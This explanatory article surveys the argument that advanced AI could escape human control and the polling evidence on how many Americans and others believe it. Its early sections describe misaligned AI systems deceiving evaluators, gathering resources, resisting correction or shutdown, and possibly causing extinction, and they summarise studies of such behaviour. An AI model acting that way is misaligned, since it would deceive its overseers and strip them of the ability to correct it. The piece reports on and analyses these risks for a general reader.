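# Public awareness of AI risk, and why most people do not think the world order must change

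## What AI risk is, and what it means to say the world order must change

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because somebody uses it to do enormous harm. At its worst it is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The worry is about as old as the computer, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with the help of over 100 experts, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it.

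Some people who take the danger seriously also argue that the world order must change. They say that a system in which sovereign states and private companies compete, with no authority above them able to enforce common rules, cannot cope with advanced AI. Most of the public does not hold both views, although by autumn 2026 majorities in US polls voiced concern about the danger. A person can accept that the danger is real and still doubt the remedy, so the two need separate treatment.

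### How a superintelligence might escape control

The argument about losing control mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It starts from how companies build modern AI. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called "weights", until the system's outputs score well, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can then set the system's goals by editing the weights by hand, or say with certainty why it made a particular choice.

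Training can leave a system with a goal its makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, the training may reward a stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but not better at answering correctly. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

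In a game this is harmless, but the same kind of mistake could be dangerous in a system that can make long plans and outwit the people supervising it. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A capable system with a mistaken goal would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction, whatever the goal was. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require the system to hate people. Scher and colleagues think an AI could cause extinction deliberately, to stop humans from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that didn't include human survival. They also fear there would be little time to correct an error. Once AI can do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and the move to substantially superhuman systems might take months or a few years.

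In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would make an AI system hard to control. They rated the evidence overall "weakly plausible", which is a grade of its quality, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, from several independent demonstrations, though mostly in artificial settings. The two available studies of whether systems can copy themselves without help had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against systems understanding their own situation.

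The studies covered systems only up to mid-2025, and AI has advanced since. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, still judged that systems at that time lacked the abilities to cause loss of control. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems "are an imminent concern". Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The case rests on reasoning about future systems, and laboratory results only partly support it, so a person can know all of it and remain unconvinced.

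### Misuse and everyday harms

AI risk also includes misuse, where the system does what its user wants and the user intends serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Unlike loss of control, misuse requires a malicious person. A misaligned superintelligence could cause a disaster even if the company running it were careful and well-meaning.

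Everyday harms from AI are separate from the risk of catastrophe. AI may take people's jobs, invent facts, help fraudsters write scams or make users of "companion" apps lonelier. Some of these harms already have victims who can describe them, and all of them can be serious without a catastrophe. People who say they are "worried about AI" may mean any of these harms, and a translator who fears losing work has not expressed a view about extinction.

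### The vulnerable world

So far the argument has not involved states or treaties. A company that came to fear its own product could stop making it, but its competitors might continue, which is why the world order becomes relevant.

The most general form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if people keep inventing, some capability will sooner or later make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in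 world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The "semi-anarchic" condition has three features: states have limited power to stop crimes before they happen, the world has limited power to make states cooperate, and people and governments act from widely differing motives. To show why these features matter, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

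People's differing motives would then lead to disaster. Nearly everyone would choose not to build a bomb from glass and a battery, but a few people would build one out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and some of them would not care whether they survived. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Making humanity gentler would not help much, because if a handful of bombers is enough, the number of people willing to do it has to fall almost to zero. Bostrom guesses that halving that number might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%.

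Since motives are so hard to change, prevention would have to rely on policing. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are ready to die, so the police would have to catch every one of them before they act. No state can do that today; even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. Bostrom sketches a system that might make it possible, in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings for suspicious acts. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

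Even if most countries policed their citizens perfectly, people could still make the bombs in a single state that refused to watch its citizens so closely, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. States can also be the danger themselves. If some weapon let whoever struck first win unharmed, each government would have reason to attack first for fear that the other would. Policing at home would not remove that fear; only an arrangement that could bind the states themselves would. Bostrom cites a discouraging precedent from the Cold War, when both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

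Bostrom does not require all three features to change in every case, because which of them matters depends on the technology. An AI that helped anyone to design a plague would resemble the easy bomb, and policing would matter most. A race to superintelligence has few competitors, at least while the most advanced systems need thousands of expensive chips, and the problem is their incentives. In a note, Bostrom describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up its lead to somebody more reckless. Solving this problem would take a rule that binds all the competitors at once, which is missing today, and making every person wear a surveillance tag would not help.

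Bostrom stops short of calling for world government and mass surveillance, though the essay is easy to read that way. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also leaves open whether these measures would be worth having. Strong surveillance could protect despots from revolt, and if a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival state left to show a better way.

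### An agency, a treaty or a world authority

People who want the world order to change because of AI disagree about how much it should change. The mildest of the main proposals came from OpenAI, a company that was building the technology. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Smaller projects would be exempt, and each country would decide questions such as what an AI may say. They did not want to halt superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The UN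 Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also asked world leaders for a governance model to manage the "existential threat" from AI, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument that states have an international duty to regulate the technology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt the development of superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky is quoted calling anything short of an effective treaty "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the signatories might have to use military force against a country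 that pressed ahead with development.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that counts the calculations used to train each AI system. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would be illegal, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain only about six months, so the treaty has to cover the whole world. They concede that it would mean giving up useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian power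 and require political will that does not yet exist.

An enforced global halt would be a far-reaching change because it goes beyond ordinary regulation and alters who can compel whom. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call such a regime "precedented in the world order", citing the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. On their account, states would remain sovereign in everything else.

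The strongest version puts a single authority over the world. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes this for AI alone, giving one international facility a monopoly on developing advanced AI. A world state would go further, and it is hard to find anyone who demands one because of AI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, only ask scholars and philanthropists to invest more in studying the possibilities for world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* forecasts that the first project to build AI with human-level ability in all areas might become a world government in practice, because the project's board would control what the AI does.

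Many people who fear AI reject a world state or propose measures that don't require one. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted leaves power with the United States and China, and OpenAI's founders proposed an inspection agency with a narrow scope. The reluctance extends well beyond people who think about AI. Even *The controversial case for a world government*, published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, grants that committed cosmopolitans such as Jürgen Habermas and Martha Nussbaum think a world state goes too far.

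### Five steps from hearing of the danger to wanting a new order

Between ignorance of AI risk and support for a treaty or a world authority lie several separate judgements, and surveys often measure only one of them. It helps to split them into five:

1. Having heard of the danger.
2. Thinking that it is real.
3. Ranking it high among one's concerns, which pollsters call salience.
4. Backing regulation or a slowdown, of a kind that existing governments can order.
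5. Backing far-reaching change, such as an enforced global halt or an international authority over AI.

Imagine a respondent called Denise, who runs a garden centre in Ohio. She has heard on the radio that some scientists think AI could wipe out humanity, but she may dismiss the idea as a film plot. If a long article persuades her that the scientists have a point, she may still worry much more about her mother's care and the price of diesel. If she starts to worry about AI most weeks, she may still oppose new laws because she feels Congress would make a mess of it. If she comes to support laws that require safety tests and a slower pace, she may still object to foreign inspectors in American data centres or to bombing a country that breaks a treaty. Even if she accepts those measures, she can still reject a world government.

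Denise could also take the steps out of order. She might support a halt because her son lost his work as an illustrator, while thinking the talk of extinction is silly. Scher and colleagues expect such allies, since a halt would also address mass unemployment. A pollster who asked Denise only about the halt would put her in the same group as Yudkowsky.

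## What the public knows and believes about AI risk

Since late 2022, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI could end humanity. In 2026, the share who thought extinction likely, or were concerned about it, ranged across polls from about a quarter to about three quarters. Some of the gap reflects a change of opinion during the year, but more probably comes from how the questions were worded. These surveys mostly cover the first two of the five steps, hearing of the danger and thinking it is real.

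Almost every American has heard of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in summer 2026 and found that 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, while 5% had come across nothing at all. Far fewer link AI to human extinction unless someone suggests the link.

### Naming AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants more people to know about existential risks, has measured unprompted awareness of AI risk since December 2022. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) describes the method. Respondents list, from most to least probable, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The Observatory counts a respondent as aware if AI appears anywhere on the list. It accepts "robots"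 and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 7% of respondents named AI. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, and 24% in December 2025, the wave covered in Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. By August 2026 it was 34%.

Each survey has only 300 respondents. In a random sample of that size, chance alone could move a result of 34% by about five points in either direction. The rise from 12% to 15% could therefore be noise, while the ten-point rise between December 2025 and August 2026 is too large to be easily explained by chance. But the sample is not random, because the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for pay. It accepts adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English. People who use such a website may well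 have read more about AI than their neighbours. The trend is therefore more believable than the percentage in any single survey, since the question and the recruiting method stayed the same.

The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that some respondents evidently do not take the questions seriously and that some contradict themselves. The post says that 34% on its own is not "a very meaningful number", although the headline gives it as the share of the whole US public.

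"Aware" also has an unusual meaning here, because the question measures how readily AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction, not whether people believe it could be one. A professor who knows the argument thoroughly but ranks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change above AI counts as unaware, while someone who writes "robots" only to fill the third line counts as aware, even if they find the idea absurd. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities put an open question to 1,452 British adults. Its report, *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), says that the choice between free recall and rating a list depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

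### Why polls range from a quarter to three quarters

The figures in headlines usually come from prompted questions, which name the danger and ask for a reaction. The lowest prominent US result from 2026 came from the online magazine The Argument, which polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

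In mid-September, the London polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which followed two weeks later, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

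| Pollster | Date (2026) | Respondents | Subject of the question | Strongest answers | With the milder answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May–June | 3,008 registered voters | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely | not reported |
| Existential Risk Observatory | August | 300 adults on Prolific | Three possible causes of extinction (open) | 34% named AI | does not apply |
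| Public First, in The Express Tribune | September | 2,064 adults | How big is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | 37% significant or almost certain | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | US adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 73% at least somewhat |

The share of people who chose the strongest answer ranges from 27% to 38%, which is a much narrower range than the headlines suggest. Headline figures vary more mostly because of how they treat people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat". If a newspaper counts them with the firm believers, it reports a large majority rather than a minority.

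The same opinion can produce different answers in different surveys. Suppose Denise, the garden centre owner from Ohio, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in fifty. She would not tell The Argument that extinction was likely. She might well tell Public First that the risk was moderate, because a one-in-fifty chance of everybody dying is serious. She could tell Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned. On the Observatory's form she might write "nuclear war, climate, a virus" and count as unaware.

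The surveys of 2026 also took place at different points in an eventful year, so the date may account for part of the difference. Spring 2023 offers a cleaner comparison, because several pollsters questioned Americans at about the same time. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023, partly to check some striking results that the polling company YouGov had just published. With the Observatory's wave from the same month, the figures were:

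- 4% chose AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction (Rethink Priorities).
- 9% thought extinction caused by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities).
- 12% named AI unprompted (Existential Risk Observatory).
- 22% thought extinction caused by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities).
- 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction, with no time limit (YouGov).
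- 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov).

The 4%, 9% and 22% come from the same respondents, so neither the survey date nor the sample can explain the differences between them. Extending the deadline from 10 years to 50 more than doubled the share. YouGov set no deadline, and its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future, as Rethink Priorities notes. YouGov also offered "somewhat likely" where Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" and "moderately likely". Someone who thinks the chance is small but real could therefore be counted in YouGov's 44% for choosing "somewhat likely" but left out of Rethink Priorities' 22% for choosing "slightly likely".

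In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% answered somewhat or very likely, about twice the share that The Argument found eight months later. This gap is harder to explain, since both polls asked about likelihood. Half of the believers are very unlikely to have changed their minds in between, because general attitudes to AI barely moved over the same months. The answer "somewhat likely" probably accounts for some of the gap. Some people may also read "destroy humanity" as the ruin of society, a weaker claim than extinction. The Argument polled only registered voters, while YouGov polled adults, but it is implausible that those groups differ enough to double the figure.

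### What "concerned" means

The word "concerned" causes trouble of its own. Rethink Priorities point out that a person asked how concerned they are about AI ending the human race can understand the question in at least three ways:

1. How probable is it?
2. How bad would it be if it happened?
3. How anxious do you feel about it?

Under the second reading, nearly everyone should answer "very concerned", because the death of all humans would be about as bad as anything could be. A respondent who thinks the chance is negligible can therefore give the same answer as one who worries about it a lot. Quinnipiac's wording makes that answer especially easy to give, because the pollster asks about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and such a threat need not be likely.

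Poll questions that use the word "concerned" do not always produce higher figures than those that use "likely". YouGov's two results from 2023 were almost the same, at 46% for "concerned" and 44% for "likely". The choice of word apparently made little difference when both questions offered a "somewhat" option. Many respondents may not draw the distinctions that pollsters have in mind, and may use any question about AI and catastrophe to report how they feel about AI.

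Two further results suggest that people do not treat human survival as a separate and more extreme concern than AI in general. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, including 38% who were very concerned. Six months later, the share who were very concerned about human survival was also 38%. If people saw survival as a separate matter, we would expect the second figure to be lower, although alarming news that summer may have raised it.

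In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race, without specifying which technology. Only 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That is lower than the 46% YouGov found in 2023 for AI alone, and far lower than Quinnipiac's 73%. Logically, it should be higher, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race must also fear that some technology will, and the general question also covers people who fear nuclear weapons. Naming AI seems to prompt a worry that the general question does not.

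In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society, to separate active worry from agreement with a pollster. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, but 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Worry is probably higher now, more than three years later, but the survey still shows that far more people can tell pollsters they are concerned than spend any time worrying.

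### Which danger people have in mind

Most Americans expect AI to surpass human intelligence, which is a premise of the argument that people could lose control of it. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than humans. In the YouGov survey of early 2026, 19% thought some technology had already done so and another 46% expected it eventually. In the Yahoo News poll described by SmarterArticles, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. That was ten points more than the share who expected it to destroy humanity, so at least some people expect humanity to lose control of AI but survive.

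When asked to choose, however, more Americans worry about misuse of AI than about loss of control. Quinnipiac University pollsters asked which worried respondents more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose the agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% gave no opinion.

Quinnipiac's question made people choose between two fears that they could hold together, so the 33% doesn't measure how many Americans fear autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Still, the preference for blaming humans matters, because a person who mainly fears criminals with AI has less reason to want a halt to superintelligence than a person who fears the superintelligence itself.

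Belief in clever machines is more common than knowledge of the technical case for AI risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tested Americans on what AI systems could do. Just under half correctly judged whether AI could deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged whether it could act to prevent its own shutdown. Those two abilities are central to the case that a superintelligence could escape control. Many people who call the danger likely have evidently reached that view for other reasons, perhaps because of films or a general distrust of AI companies.

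### AI among other causes of extinction

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 US adult citizens in August 2025, shows how people rank AI against other threats, which a poll about AI alone cannot do. Respondents could pick up to three things from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, about level with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and a little above a religious apocalypse (12%) and the death of the bees (11%).

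Fewer people chose AI from the list than named it without a prompt four months later, when 24% did so in the Observatory's open question. The samples differed, and some opinion may have shifted between August and December. But the list also reminded people of asteroids and volcanoes, which they might not have thought of otherwise, and each of those competed with AI for three places. More people express fear of AI when a question mentions only AI, but listing ten other risks alongside it can lower the number who choose it.

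This competition can distort comparisons between political parties. In the August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, but the gap may not mean that Republicans were more afraid of it. Democrats had fewer picks left for AI because 56% of them chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when respondents had to name a single cause and 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI.

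Questions about AI alone produce different results. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. In 2023 the figures were 42% and 45%, so the whole increase came from liberals. The September poll for Politico found a smaller gap, with majorities on both sides seeing at least a moderate risk (70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's).

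YouGov's list predates the warnings of autumn 2026 by a year, so AI would probably rank higher today. But it would have to gain a great deal to overtake nuclear war. In the 2023 survey, where each person could choose only one cause, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

### General attitudes to AI

Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and the balance hardly changed between the summers of 2023 and 2026. The best long series of surveys comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited or more concerned. In Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in late June, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52%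 in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since.

Meanwhile, the share who named AI as a cause of extinction rose from 12% in April 2023 to 24% in December 2025. Unease about AI in daily life and the thought of extinction therefore seem partly separate, and one can grow while the other does not. Pew finished its fieldwork before the incidents and warnings of July to September, so its 52% does not reflect any reaction to them.

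Other surveys also find pessimism that has little to do with extinction. In a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found similar views about AI's effect on the United States over the next 10 years, with 39% expecting a negative effect, 18% a positive one, and 35% equal amounts of good and bad.

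Annenberg's two 2026 surveys also covered the effects people expected AI to have on 13 specific areas. People were most pessimistic about privacy, which 69% expected AI to harm and 6% expected it to help, followed by children's online safety and jobs. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. The 13 areas did not include extinction or loss of control.

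Answers about whether AI will do more good than harm depend on the question's wording as much as answers about extinction do. In early 2023 Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Two months later Rethink Priorities found 48%. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" made people think of hostile robots. Its own survey also offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way did not have to choose "equal". When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 about AI's effect on day-to-day life, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Those figures had hardly changed since March, despite a summer of alarming news.

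### Outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, the median share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%. The United States and Italy had the highest share, at 50%, and South Korea had the lowest, at 16%. In the median country, more people were equally concerned and excited than were mainly concerned.

International surveys by the polling company Ipsos, which publishes a yearly AI Monitor, show even more optimism. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% of respondents across the countries covered in 2025 thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. In YouGov's American survey of August 2025, only 25% thought that the benefits of AI for society outweighed the drawbacks. The two results are not strictly comparable, but the difference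 is large even allowing for how the questions differed. YouGov let people answer that the benefits and drawbacks were about equal, and Ipsos's phrase "products and services" calls to mind a helpful app more than a threat to society.

Public opinion in Australia and Britain resembles that in the United States. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians thought that AI's risks to society outweighed its benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, in which 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. That survey came before the September warnings, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that concern has grown since.

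These results mostly concern AI in general. Figures on extinction are much scarcer outside the United States, but Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) provides one for Australia. In a text-message survey of 3,543 adults that October, a quarter believed that AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023, and 65% thought that AI created more problems than it solved. At least 40% therefore saw AI as a net problem but not as an extinction risk within that period.

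The Australian 25% is also surprisingly low, since respondents only had to agree that AI presented a risk at all. The 20-year limit may explain part of it, and the survey took place almost a year before the American polls of September 2026. Still, the American majorities may not exist elsewhere. The surveys described here include no data on extinction from India, China or Nigeria, and people's optimism about AI products there doesn't show what they think about the distant future.

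### How far to trust the polls

Some pollsters use probability samples, which means they pick people at random from a nearly complete list of the population and nobody can volunteer. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a British panel restricted to people at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master list, a method Verian admits is relatively expensive. Pew and Annenberg also use probability panels in the United States, and for years Pew lent tablets and data plans to panel members without home internet so that they could take its online surveys.

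YouGov's panel is opt-in, meaning that people choose to join it. The company weights their answers so that the sample matches the population in age, sex, race, education, past votes and several other characteristics. In its August 2025 survey, the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so the most heavily weighted person's answer counted almost 100 times as much as the least. Weighting can correct for too few young men or too many graduates, but not for a trait that YouGov does not measure, such as an unusual interest in technology among people who enjoy online surveys.

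The Pew and Annenberg results above come from probability samples but concern daily life, jobs and society, while most of the extinction figures come from opt-in or online polls. Nobody can therefore check YouGov's 53% or Public First's 63% against a probability survey with the same wording. The official margins of error do not help much, because they cover only random sampling error. Public First's margin is 2.2 points, but a change in wording can move a result by 20 points or more.

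Polls by advocacy groups deserve extra caution, mainly because of the questions the groups choose to ask. The Future of Life Institute reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects excellent safeguards could agree with that, and so could someone who thinks anything powerful does harm without proper safeguards. "Significant harm" can also mean much less than extinction. The result is probably accurate for the question asked, but it doesn't estimate how many Americans expect a catastrophe.

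However, pollsters who sympathise with concerns about AI risk do not always report higher figures. Rethink Priorities has close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, yet it published some of the lowest figures of 2023. It also tested whether people were hiding their opinions for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. On the theory that people are more candid about others than about themselves, it asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents held the view themselves. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that some people may have understated their fear, but respondents may instead have overestimated other people's.

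Many respondents may also have had no opinion before the pollster asked. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions". The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same 1,241 people about AI's expected impact on the country twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 no relation. Over the same period, the national share of pessimists barely moved, from 42% to 39%, so many people must have changed their answers in directions that cancelled out. Answers about extinction, which fewer people have thought through, could easily be less steady.

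## Where experts and the public disagree

AI experts are far more hopeful than the public about what AI will do for work, medicine and daily life. They disagree very widely with one another about the risk of extinction, but the typical AI researcher seems, if anything, less alarmed about it than the typical American. The divide is therefore not simply between experts who see a danger and a public that has missed it.

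### Benefits, jobs and daily life

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences. Some of these conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so an "expert" here may be a sociologist rather than an engineer. Pew had no reliable data on the whole profession with which to weight the experts' answers, so the expert figures describe only those who replied.

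| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
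| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% |

Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in wording cannot explain gaps of 40 or 50 points. But experts were more pessimistic than the public about some jobs. Sixty-two percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and experts were also more likely to expect losses among lawyers. The two groups were almost equally pessimistic about elections, where only about one in ten in each expected AI to do any good.

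The experts and the public also agreed about government regulation. According to Pew Research Center, 56% of the experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most people in both groups had little confidence that it would regulate AI effectively.

The last row of the table matters most for AI risk. Experts were less likely than the public to expect major harm to humans, and 46% of them called it unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. "Major harm" can mean much less than extinction.

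The British public is also less hopeful about AI than researchers are. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, compared a worldwide survey of AI researchers with an official survey of the British public. Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives. Yet both groups picked the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

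Many experts who are hopeful about AI apparently accept that it is dangerous and think it worth having anyway. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Luye Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of the public saw both.

The experts' answers to Pew are now more than two years old, though the public's general attitude to AI has hardly changed since then.

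### The probability researchers give to extinction

The most quoted figures on what AI researchers think about extinction come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people took part. Most respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Chance decided which of three versions each person saw:

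- Future AI advances cause this outcome, with no time limit (median 5%, mean 16.2%).
- Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years (median 5%, mean 14.4%).
- Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it (median 10%, mean 19.4%).

The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. They differ here because a minority gave very high numbers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 20 and 87%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, as in the first version of the question, and the 87% answer accounts for more than half of the mean.

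A journalist could therefore accurately report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of doom, using the median, or a 16% chance, using the mean. The median better reflects what a typical researcher believes. The mean is more useful to someone who thinks the pessimistic minority may know something the others don't.

The answers also break a rule of probability. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third version should produce a lower figure than the first. It produced a higher one, as it did in the team's 2022 survey. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Americans similarly expressed more fear that AI would end the human race than that any technology would.

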